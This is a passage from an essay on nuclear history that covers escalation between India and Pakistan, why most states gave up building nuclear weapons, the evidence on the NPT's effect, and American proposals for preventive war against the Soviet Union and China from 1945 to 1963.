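The United States and the Soviet Union never again had a confrontation as dangerous as the one over Cuba. Dobrynin, who stayed in Washington until 1986, wrote that it was the only Cold War episode with a real potential for a military clash between them. That suggests the two governments learned from the crisis, although Europe's borders also became more settled and both sides built forces that could survive an attack.

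The level of force in crises between India and Pakistan has risen. India kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control in 1999, bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019, and struck air bases across the country in 2025. Each crisis may have taught the two governments that they could use more force than they had thought without starting a nuclear war. The fighting also became shorter, from more than two months in 1999 to four days in 2025. Shorter crises look safer if each side knows how much force the other will tolerate before using nuclear weapons. But if they are finding that limit by using a little more force each time, they may cross it before they know where it is.

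### Records that could settle the disputes

Russian naval records of the submarines' voyage could show whether Savitsky gave a nuclear order and whether anyone began to carry it out. Soviet air force orders from November 1983 would show whether the loaded aircraft were preparing to strike first or only to retaliate. Britain still withholds an intelligence report on the Soviet response to Able Archer. The National Security Archive reports that the US State Department removed 15 pages about the exercise, including Perroots's memo, from a history it had already published.

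The most useful evidence about 2022 would be what Putin asked his generals to prepare and whether warheads left storage. If the warheads never moved, the 50% estimate would look more like a worst case than a measure of how close he came to using one. Pakistan's orders to its nuclear units on 10 May 2025 would show whether the strikes on its air bases led anyone to prepare a nuclear weapon.

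## How far nuclear weapons spread and why most states stopped

Crises like those over Cuba and Kargil require two nuclear-armed rivals, and such pairs are rare because most states never built the bomb. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is good evidence for decentralized management if governments held back by choice and by agreement with one another. It is weaker evidence if they could not build a bomb, did not need one, or stopped because a stronger state forced them to.

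### Kennedy's warning

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that unless the nuclear test ban talks succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. By 1975 there were seven, counting Israel's undeclared weapons and India's single test.

Kennedy's figure of 25 was the top of a range. He gave it while arguing for a treaty, and it assumed there would be no treaty, though writers often quote it as a forecast that failed. The partial test ban followed less than five months later. The U.S. State Department's *Draft Position Paper*, from the Johnson years, also gave a conditional figure of ten nuclear states and then possibly twenty if governments failed to solve the problem. Some officials expected fewer. Knox and Squassoni (2021) cite a Defense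 Department memo from early 1963 that predicted eight new nuclear states, for a total of twelve. There are nine today, somewhat fewer than the memo predicted and far fewer than 25.

The forecasters were also wrong about which states would build the bomb, and the ability to build one was evidently a poor guide. In the early 1960s American intelligence analysts were watching eight candidates: China, Israel, India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany. The first three built the bomb, but the other five, all rich democracies, did not. Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa also built it, though they were not on the list.

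### Counting nuclear programmes

The political scientist Philipp Bleek provides the most careful count in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017). He finds that 31 states explored the idea of a weapons programme, 17 launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. The ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa.

About a third of the states that looked into nuclear weapons acquired them, but well over half of those that started a programme did. Most of the states that stopped did so early, before they had spent much money or built much that an inspector could find.

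The middle figure is somewhat uncertain. The Belfer Center and the James Martin Center published the paper jointly, but Belfer's summary gives 17 programmes, while the James Martin Center's almost identical summary gives Bleek's total as 16. A single doubtful case could account for the difference, and there are several. Sweden's military researchers, for example, said for years that they were only studying how to protect the country from nuclear attack, but this research also taught them a good deal about designing a bomb. Anyone counting weapons programmes has to decide whether to include that work and, if so, from what year.

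Deciding whether and when a state acquired nuclear weapons is no simpler. India exploded a device in 1974 but had no weapon ready to deliver until years later. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet warheads in their territory after 1991, but Moscow kept control of them. Counting those three would raise the number of states that have ever had nuclear weapons from ten to thirteen, and the number that gave them up from one to four.

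The pace slowed on any of these counts. Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* finds that only two states built a bomb in the late Cold War, and that since then one state has gained nuclear weapons and one has given them up.

### States that turned back

Sweden came close to a decision on nuclear weapons in the 1950s, when its military leaders wanted small ones to stop a Soviet landing. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's organization led the opposition. Prime Minister Tage Erlander put off the decision and let research continue. The delay helped the opponents. Officers realized that a bomb would take money from aircraft and ships, and the United States offered cheap reactor fuel on condition that Sweden used it peacefully. Swedish planners also privately expected Western help in a war. By the time Sweden signed the NPT in 1968, little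 of its weapons programme remained.

Argentina and Brazil are the best example of two rivals restraining their nuclear programs themselves. In the 1970s and 1980s both worked on uranium enrichment outside international inspection, partly under military control, though it is unclear whether either government ever firmly decided to build a weapon. After civilians replaced the generals in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, the two presidents began visiting each other's secret plants. In 1990 both countries renounced nuclear explosives, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency in which Brazilians inspect Argentine sites and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones. Neither country belonged to the NPT at the time. However, their rivalry was mild compared with other nuclear rivalries, because they had not fought each other since 1852.

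South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. The apartheid government wanted them because it was isolated and feared Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa. By the time F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was fading. De Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation and ordered engineers to dismantle its six finished bombs. He told the public only in 1993. Many observers suspect that his government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the black majority government that would follow it.

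When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had roughly 1,900 long-range warheads on its territory, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus fewer than a hundred. In 1992 all three promised to join the NPT without nuclear weapons. Ukraine bargained longest and received reactor fuel, American money for dismantling missiles and, in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, a promise from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. The last warheads left the three countries by the end of 1996.

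Russia broke its promise in 2014 and again in 2022, and many Ukrainians now regret the bargain. But keeping the warheads would have been harder than this regret suggests. Ukraine would have had to override Moscow's controls and build an industry to maintain the weapons, all while poor, newly independent and under pressure from both Washington and Moscow. Even so, a government deciding today whether to trust a written assurance will remember that Russia broke this one.

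| State | Furthest point reached | Turned back | Joined the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Weapons research | By the mid-1960s | 1970 |
| Argentina | Uninspected enrichment | 1990 | 1995 |
| Brazil | Uninspected enrichment | 1990 | 1998 |
| South Africa | Six bombs | 1989–90 | 1991 |
| Belarus | Inherited Soviet warheads | 1992 | 1993 |
| Kazakhstan | Inherited Soviet warheads | 1992 | 1994 |
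| Ukraine | Inherited Soviet warheads | 1992–94 | 1994 |

In the first four cases, the government had turned back before it joined the treaty, so the treaty can hardly have stopped it, but membership let each of them prove the change to outsiders. For the former Soviet republics, joining was part of the bargain. South Korea ratified first and gave up its French plutonium plant the next year, both under American pressure.

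### States that went ahead

Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. France supplied Israel's reactor at Dimona in the late 1950s. American scientists visited it during the 1960s but did not find the underground plant that separated its plutonium. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir apparently reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce a bomb, and the United States would stop pressing it to sign the treaty.

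Recent defeats by stronger neighbours mattered more to the governments of India and Pakistan than anything in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. India refused to join the treaty because it let China keep nuclear weapons but forbade India to have them. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* notes that this division into haves and have-nots still causes resentment. Pakistan began its own nuclear programme in 1972, weeks after Indian forces helped its eastern half break away as Bangladesh.

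Technology from Pakistan's programme then spread to other states. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, took home designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, in the mid-1970s. From the 1980s he and a network of business people on several continents sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They also supplied Libya with a bomb design. In October 2003 Western authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya had been negotiating secretly with Washington and London, and it gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in early 2004, and President Musharraf pardoned him.

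The Khan network exposed a weakness in a system built on promises between governments. Many of the network's suppliers were private firms in countries that belonged to the NPT and observed export controls. The network ordered parts separately, through middlemen, so a factory making one component might not know what it was for. Western intelligence services had known for years that Khan was buying parts for Pakistan, but they were slow to see that he had also begun selling.

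North Korea is the treaty's clearest failure, because it was a member. It joined in 1985, and inspectors who arrived in 1992 found evidence that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production, but the deal collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. The other members had more than a decade's warning but could not agree on a way to stop it. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire.

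### Cost, politics and protection

The Defense Department's 1963 memo gave several reasons states might decide against building nuclear weapons: cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, international repercussions, moral pressure, and the hope that the weapons would not spread. Scholars have since argued mostly about which of these reasons mattered.

Cost and technical difficulty explain less than one might expect. Making the uranium or plutonium is the hardest part, and other dangerous technologies may have no comparably difficult step. But Pakistan and North Korea managed it while poor, and CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that dozens of states now have the money and skill to build a bomb and have not. Difficulty does slow programmes down. If a programme takes ten years, rivals have more time to find it, and the government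 that started it may lose power or change its mind before it is finished.

Domestic politics may explain why states with similar means chose differently. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen compares East Asia with the Middle East. She argues that leaders who stake their political survival on exports and foreign investment avoid the bomb because it would scare off the partners they need. Leaders whose supporters depend on protected industries and the army have less to lose. Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), looks at the leaders themselves. He thinks leaders decide to build a bomb only if they have both a deep fear of an enemy and great pride in their nation, and that few have had both.

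Solingen's theory fits Argentina and Brazil fairly well, since they turned away from secrecy as they moved to civilian rule and more open economies. It fits South Korea less well, because the country's president wanted a bomb during one of the fastest export booms in history. Hymans's theory is harder to test, because historians usually study a leader's pride and fear after they know what he decided.

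Security comes closer to explaining the failures. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, classify each potential nuclear state by the threat it faced, its strength relative to its enemies and the protection it had from allies. They argue that a state needs a serious threat to want the bomb, and enough strength, or a strong enough ally, to keep its enemies from attacking while it builds one. A reliable ally removes the motive, so the states most likely to build a bomb are those that doubt their ally's protection or are strong enough to do without it. Israel, India and Pakistan all faced serious threats without an ally they could count on. Most of the rich democracies on the American list of 1963 had an ally's security guarantee.

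On this account, Japan and West Germany had little need to trust their neighbours' promises because they trusted America's promise to defend them. Their restraint is therefore stronger evidence that a powerful protector can persuade states not to build nuclear weapons than that equals can cooperate to avoid them.

### Does the treaty change what states do?

Supporters of the NPT point out that no state has produced nuclear weapons while under its inspections, and that North Korea left the treaty before testing one. According to CSIS, the treaty could restrain its members in two ways. Inspections make cheating easier to detect, so governments worry less about their neighbours and have more to fear if they cheat themselves. Membership also gives companies that run nuclear power stations a reason to lobby their own governments to comply, because they do not want to lose foreign fuel and equipment.

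Iraq showed how limited the inspections were. Until 1991 inspectors mostly checked that the material a state had declared was where it should be, and seldom looked for material it had left out. Iraq, a treaty member, had been enriching uranium at sites it had never declared. The IAEA then began looking for undeclared material as well, and since 1997 it has offered states an additional protocol that gives inspectors more access. Even so, the agency largely missed the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

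Sceptics such as Richard Betts think the treaty is mostly a result of restraint, not its cause. In their view, states that don't want a bomb sign willingly, and the rest stay out or cheat. Simply comparing members with non-members cannot refute this. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries want the bomb and will pursue it whether or not they join the treaty. If five of them join along with the other 80 countries, about 6% of the 85 members will have a weapons programme, compared with all 15 non-members. The treaty would appear to prevent weapons programmes even though it had no effect.

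Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). As CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains, they used measurable characteristics to estimate how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, then matched cases that looked alike except that one country had joined and the other had not. In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members, almost six times the 1.14% for members. Of the 13 earlier statistical studies they surveyed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

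Matching balances only what researchers can measure, and governments hide a wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. That makes minor omissions less worrying, but a leader's wish for a bomb is a major one, because it affects both whether the country joins the treaty and whether it starts a weapons programme. The bias could also run the other way. Washington pushed South Korea into the treaty because it suspected a weapons programme, and cases like that understate the treaty's effect.

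Comparing members with non-members is also difficult because almost every state now belongs to the treaty, and the few outside it are mostly there because they have the bomb. Useful comparisons must therefore come largely from the treaty's first two decades, when the superpowers were also pressing their allies to join and to forgo nuclear weapons. The sixfold figure probably includes some of the effect of that pressure. It is still more plausible than not that the treaty had a real effect, since inspections helped expose the North Korean and Iranian programmes, and a government that expects exposure has another reason not to start a programme.

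### The treaty in 2026

Members of the NPT meet roughly every five years to review it. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome, as had the previous two, in 2015 and 2022. Hossain (2026), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife*, reports that members could not agree even on a final draft that had weakened much of the language on the nuclear states' obligations.

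The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the conference on behalf of campaign groups, objects that none of the five recognized nuclear powers is negotiating disarmament. It adds that France has announced an increase in its arsenal, and that nuclear-armed states have attacked two treaty members without nuclear weapons, Ukraine and Iran. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said it was "simply wrong" for nuclear states to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

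History gives some support to the assumption she rejected. In 1965 the American government's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation thought it unlikely that other states would abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers kept up their arms race. The superpowers kept it up for another two decades, and most states abstained anyway. Treaty members remain divided. Scheinman (2021) describes some who expect new arms control agreements to influence whether states seek the bomb, and others who are less sure. A failed conference leaves every legal obligation in place. It reflects ill feeling among the members more than it causes proliferation, though repeated failures could make leaving the treaty seem less shocking.

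Doubts among American allies are a more direct danger, because several of them could build a bomb. In a Gallup Korea poll in late August 2026, 65% of South Koreans favoured having nuclear weapons, including 60% of the governing party's supporters, and 30% were opposed (Kim 2026, in the Korean report *65% Agree That Our Country Should Also Arm Itself with Nuclear Weapons*). In a poll taken almost the same week, 71% of Americans opposed a South Korean bomb (The Korea Times 2026, *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project*). An American survey found that if either Japan or South Korea acquired nuclear weapons, support for them in the other could rise rapidly (Dang 2026, *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*).

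Poland's former president Andrzej Duda told Euronews (2026) that he would like his country to have nuclear weapons, but the practical dispute there is over hosting an ally's. Notes from Poland covered that dispute in August in *Polish president's office criticises government for rejecting hosting of allied nuclear weapons* (2026). By October the defence minister was signalling that Poland wanted to host French and American weapons, according to RBC-Ukraine. Hosting would not add to the number of nuclear states, and a government that asks for it is trying to strengthen a security guarantee it still wants.

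Polls of this kind exaggerate the danger if respondents do not think about sanctions, lost reactor fuel or the anger of the ally that protects them. South Korea's government has not started a weapons programme. After security agreements with Washington, it is pursuing nuclear-powered submarines with conventional arms. But Seoul held back in the 1970s because a dictator gave in to American threats, and an elected president with two-thirds of the public behind a bomb might find that harder to do.

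### Separating the explanations

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the treaty. The next best test would be to compare states that joined for some reason unrelated to whether they wanted a bomb with similar states that stayed out. Such reasons are hard to find. Joining to qualify for a trade agreement, for example, would not be one if Solingen is right that states eager for trade are less likely to want the bomb.

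Cabinet and military records are more promising. If the treaty restrained governments, the files of long-standing members should show ministers who wanted a weapon but dropped the idea because inspectors would find it or because the consequences of withdrawing would be too severe. If Betts is right, the files should show that nobody seriously proposed one. Sweden's papers are open, but they mostly record a decision made before the treaty. Egypt would be a better test, because its leaders had a nuclear-armed enemy next door and no dependable security guarantee. It explored building a bomb in the 1960s, signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it only in 1981.

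The coming years may bring a more dangerous test of these explanations. If South Korea lost confidence in American protection but stayed in the treaty and built no nuclear weapons, that would be strong evidence that the treaty, or the domestic forces Solingen describes, had restrained it. If Iran withdrew and its neighbours followed, that would show that the treaty had depended on each member's belief that the others would stay.

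## Proposals for preventive war against new nuclear powers, 1945 to the 1960s

Long before any treaty discouraged states from building the bomb, some well-placed people thought the United States, the only country with atomic weapons until 1949, should go to war to keep its monopoly. If it had won such a war and kept everyone else disarmed afterwards, it would have become a central authority without the consent that Lilienthal's group had hoped for. The proposals for such a war, and governments' reasons for rejecting them, are the best evidence of what central control by force would have required.

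### A small war now or a large one later

Advocates of preventive war reasoned that the American monopoly could not last. They thought that once it ended, a war between two nuclear powers was likely sooner or later, and that it would be far worse than one in which only one side had the bomb. They concluded that the United States should fight, or at least threaten to, while it still had the monopoly. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, finds this argument in Bertrand Russell's articles and treats it as a standard utilitarian argument, one that judges a policy by the total good and harm it does.

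Suppose a war now would kill *N* people and a later two-sided war would kill *M*. Let *p* be the chance of the later war if the United States waits. Let *p′* be the chance that it happens even after a preventive war, because the loser rebuilds or another country takes its place. Waiting then costs *p* × *M* deaths on average, and attacking costs *N* + *p′* × *M*. Attacking is better only if

*p* − *p′* > *N* / *M*

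These invented figures assume that the later war would kill 200 million people:

| Deaths in a war now | Chance of later war if the US waits | Chance of later war after an attack | Expected deaths, attacking | Expected deaths, waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100% | 0% | 10 million | 200 million |
| 10 million | 20% | 0% | 10 million | 40 million |
| 10 million | 20% | 16% | 42 million | 40 million |
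| 10 million | 4% | 0% | 10 million | 8 million |
| 50 million | 20% | 0% | 50 million | 40 million |

People who called a later war inevitable were using the first row. The argument for preventive war still works if the later war has only a 20% chance, provided the attack greatly reduces that chance. If the defeated country can rebuild its programme, the attacker may kill millions of people and still face most of the original danger.

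An ultimatum seems to risk fewer deaths than an attack. If the Soviet Union would give in four times out of five, the expected deaths from acting now fall from 10 million to 2 million. But anyone relying on this calculation has to estimate how likely a government is to surrender its most important weapons programme under threat, and be willing to fight if it refuses.

### Generals who wanted to strike first

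General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in the months after Hiroshima that a realistic United States would let only firm and fully trusted allies make or own atomic weapons. If any other country started making them, he wrote, the United States would destroy that country's capacity to do so before it became a threat. Groves did not expect this to happen, because he thought his country was being idealistic.

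Lackey notes that Groves predicted the Soviet Union would not have the bomb before 1965, if ever. Officials who expected a long monopoly had little reason to go to war immediately to preserve it, and the Soviet test of 1949 then removed the chance of a one-sided atomic war. Russell's forecast was more accurate. He told the House of Lords in November 1945 that the Soviets would have a bomb within a few years.

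The idea of striking first also appeared in official papers. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll concluded that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent this conclusion to President Truman with the relevant paragraphs in brackets, so that he would consider them carefully. The defence secretary, James Forrestal, pointed out a proposal to make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

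The idea of retaliating for something that has not happened yet shows how easily people confused preventive war with pre-emption. General Curtis LeMay, who took over Strategic Air Command in 1948, wanted pre-emption. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Early War Plans* (2012) reports that he denied the United States should attack Russia tomorrow, but said a man need not wait for a blow to the head before he starts to swing. His predecessor, George Kenney, said a first strike would not be preventive war "because we are already at war", reasoning by which an attack at any time would count as self-defence.

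### Did Russell urge war or only threats?

Russell is the most famous advocate, but his position is the hardest to establish because it shifted over three years and he later described it inconsistently. In October 1945 he proposed in the British magazine Cavalcade that a confederation of nations should control atomic weapons. He argued that war would be justified if the Soviet Union refused to join after being given time to consider, and that "a casus belli would not be difficult to find".

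Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes three positions: calling for immediate war, threatening war while expecting the threat to work, and threatening war while expecting the threat to fail. He finds that Russell never called for an immediate, unconditional war. In a letter of September 1945, Russell wrote that only an American war to establish a world empire could save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it. From 1945 to 1947 he publicly favoured threatening war and usually expected the threat to succeed. In December 1947, for example, he said he was inclined to think that Russia would give in to an alliance that threatened war.

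Russell became more pessimistic after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war", but he still endorsed the ultimatum. Perkins considers this position morally much worse than the earlier one, because Russell now expected the policy he recommended to cause a war.

The best-known evidence against Russell is weaker. Newspapers reported that he had called for an atomic war in a talk at Westminster School in London in November 1948. When someone asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war, he had said that, if Soviet policy did not change, the choices were war before Russia had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission, and that he clearly preferred the first. But the course he recommended in the talk was to strengthen the Western alliance until the Russians could see that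 they would lose.

In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, the philosopher David Blitz defends Russell's threat as a strategy for preventing war during a short period when pressure might work. He contrasts it with the policy of Einstein, who also wanted a world government but proposed inviting the Soviets and, if they refused, starting without them and letting them join later. Lackey is more critical of Russell, arguing that when an ultimatum demands that a state surrender its sovereignty, threatening war is almost the same as calling for it.

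Blitz and Perkins are right about what Russell said, but Lackey is more accurate about the policy's risks. Moscow had already rejected the Baruch Plan, which came without an ultimatum, and Russell had little evidence that a threat would change its answer. He also accepted that the threat might have to be carried out. In a 1959 BBC interview he said, "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

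In 1953 Russell wrote that the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war was a communist invention. After Marseille published the letter in 1954, Russell said he had forgotten ever favouring threats of such a war, although he had described them in print only three years earlier. Perkins suspects that he wanted to distract from the letter's harshest line.

Near the end of the Cavalcade article, Russell also suggested an alternative to war and submission. The United States would keep its monopoly for the time being and protect any country that joined an alliance and agreed not to make atomic bombs. He called this less desirable than a confederation but more achievable. It resembles the security guarantees that later helped persuade West Germany and Japan to do without the bomb.

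### Matthews, Anderson and von Neumann

Talk of preventive war continued after the Soviet test. On 25 August 1950, two months into the Korean War, the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in Boston that the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel ...", as Gentile quotes him. Time's *Background For War* has a blunter version, "a war of aggression for peace", with an ellipsis that seems to join two parts of the speech, though Matthews did also say that Americans would become the first "aggressors for peace". The State Department disowned the speech.

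A few days later a newspaper quoted Major General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, as saying that he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to. The Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him, apparently for saying such things in public, since Anderson had lectured officers for years on the need to destroy an enemy's air power before it could attack. Truman told the country in a broadcast on 1 September that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

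The most quoted advocate of preventive war is the Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the plutonium bomb and co-founded game theory. He supposedly said in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The line comes from his obituary in Life magazine in February 1957, so he could not confirm or correct it. It fits his politics, since he told a Senate committee in 1955 that he was violently anti-communist and more militaristic than most people. But he published no analysis recommending preventive war, so the popular story that game theory led him to support it is speculation.

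These men were less isolated than their punishments suggest. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg finds that thinking about preventive war was surprisingly widespread in the American government until late 1954. He connects it with a broader concern that the United States was losing its lead and should use it before it was gone. Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990) examines the same question for the decade after 1945.

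### Too few bombs and too many Soviet divisions

Most people who called for a war during the monopoly did not know how weak the American atomic force was. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and no more than fifty in 1948, according to Lackey's figures. Even the planners did not know, and the first joint war plan, drawn up in 1946, assumed 196 bombs, according to the Air & Space Forces Association.

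The bomber force was also unprepared. Battle (2026) writes in *Atomic Cowboys* that Strategic Air Command had only 22 aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb in 1947. Some targets were so distant that crews would have had to fly one-way missions. In one exercise nearly half the force failed to take off, and in a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, no bomber completed its mission as planned.

Many crews would also have struggled to find their targets. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949, and much of its information came from former soldiers who had fought there. The folders prepared for bomber crews were often out of date. A campaign to end the Soviet nuclear programme would have needed better information, because the programme could have continued with one undiscovered plant.

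In May 1949, a few months before the Soviet test, a committee under Air Force Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon reported on the likely effects of an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not break the people's will and might unite them behind their government. These findings did not support the idea that a short air campaign would win a war. The committee still considered atomic bombing the only way to do serious damage quickly, so the military could use the report to argue for more bombs.

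The Red Army could meanwhile have marched west. Battle counts 250 Soviet and East European divisions against fewer than twenty Western ones in 1948. Many of the Soviet divisions were under strength, but American planners still expected to lose most of the continent. Lackey concludes that a preventive war that year would have ended in a massacre of innocent people in Russia and a Soviet occupation of Western Europe. Russell had wanted a war partly to prevent such an occupation. He told a questioner at Westminster School that he expected a quick victory because people who knew had said so.

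These facts change both *N* and *p′* in the comparison of losses. The war would probably have been long, so *N* would have been much larger than the deaths from the bombing. And *p′* would have stayed high unless someone invaded and occupied the Soviet Union and kept inspecting it for decades. By the time the United States had more than a thousand bombs, in 1953, the Soviet Union had its own and had tested a thermonuclear device.

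In 1950, Time conceded that American superiority would never again be so great, because a few hundred Soviet bombs would be enough to wreck American industry. But Anderson could only have destroyed factories. Time thought the Soviets had probably already made between ten and sixty bombs and hidden them. Later estimates put the number nearer five, but American commanders would still have had to find them all.

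### Moral objections and NSC 68

Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Many Americans also believed that their country did not strike first, and after Pearl Harbor they associated surprise attacks with enemies. The airmen who would have carried out an attack also saw themselves as moral. *Embracing the Bomb* (Cillessen 1997) finds that Air Force leaders believed that bombing saved lives by shortening wars, and that an aggressor would bear the blame for any atomic war. The second belief could justify very destructive retaliation, but it did not easily justify a war that Americans started.

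The fullest official answer to these proposals is in NSC 68, a review of American strategy that the State Department's Paul Nitze and his team drafted between February and April 1950. *America's Cold Warrior* records that Nitze thought the prospect of war "considerably greater" than he had the previous autumn. NSC 68 predicted that by 1954 the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to damage the United States very seriously, the kind of forecast that advocates of preventive war relied on.

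NSC 68 nevertheless rejected preventive war, mostly on practical grounds. An atomic attack would hurt the Soviet Union badly but would probably not make it surrender, and Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. A long war would then destroy free institutions in the countries that the United States wanted to protect. NSC 68 also warned that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans. Many people abroad would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a stable order afterwards. A central authority that began with a surprise attack would therefore need a great deal of force to govern people who thought it illegitimate.

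NSC 68 allowed for pre-emption. It called for American forces to be ready to strike, if possible, before a Soviet attack landed. Its main recommendation was a large military build-up, so that the United States would not be at the Soviets' mercy when its lead disappeared.

### Eisenhower and Project Control

By 1953 the United States had the bombs it had lacked in the 1940s, and President Eisenhower took the argument for preventive war seriously. In a memorandum to John Foster Dulles that September, he worried that an endless arms race might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wrote that, if so, Americans would have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to "initiate war at the most propitious moment", but he did not recommend doing so.

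Project Control, an Air Force study that Colonel Raymond Sleeper led at the Air War College in 1953 and 1954, proposed using air power to coerce the Soviet Union. It was named after Britain's policing of parts of its empire from the air between the world wars. American aircraft would fly over the Soviet Union at will, and the United States would demand, among other things, that Soviet forces leave Eastern Europe. If the Soviets resisted, the United States would escalate, eventually to atomic bombing. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, liked the idea, but Robert Bowie, the State Department's planning chief, thought it was preventive war under another name. Bowie's description was fair, since the Soviets would almost certainly have fired on the aircraft.

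In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider provoking a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real danger to it. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to the nation's founding principles. A month later, according to his press secretary, Eisenhower asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok ruined, starving and without a government.

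The Air & Space Forces Association reports that Eisenhower said at a 1953 briefing that there were not enough bulldozers "to scrape the bodies off the streets", but it gives no source, and other accounts date the remark to 1957. His administration's policy is clear from a National Security Council paper of December 1954, which stated that the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war". Eisenhower approved the policy the following month.

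### American plans against China's bomb

The idea of preventive war returned within a decade, this time against China, a much weaker country than the Soviet Union. If Moscow stayed out, the United States could attack China's few nuclear plants without having to fight the Red Army for Europe. William Foster, President Kennedy's arms control director, recalled in 1964 that Kennedy used to think aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the plants. Foster was speaking after Kennedy's death, but documents from the time broadly support his account.

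According to Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, the Joint Chiefs listed ways to force China to accept a nuclear test ban in April 1963, from diplomacy and sabotage to conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear strike. But LeMay, their acting chairman, called overt force "unrealistic" because China might retaliate and might not keep a promise made under pressure. The Chiefs thought joint action with the Soviet Union would work better. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, point out that the Chiefs underestimated the split between the two communist powers, since they expected Moscow to have more influence on China than Washington had.

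At a White House meeting in June, officials touched on the possibility of an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear plants. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the phrase in his diary. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) shows that the government deleted the passage from the version of the diary it published.

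Kennedy then sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the test ban, and told him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme himself or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether "action" meant bombing. Khrushchev was not interested, and told Harriman that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because those without it shouted loudest. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had already raised China with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, without success.

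Taiwan was more willing. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its president, proposed that the Americans fly commandos to the Chinese nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether anyone could send 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou without losing the planes, and said he wanted no repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba.

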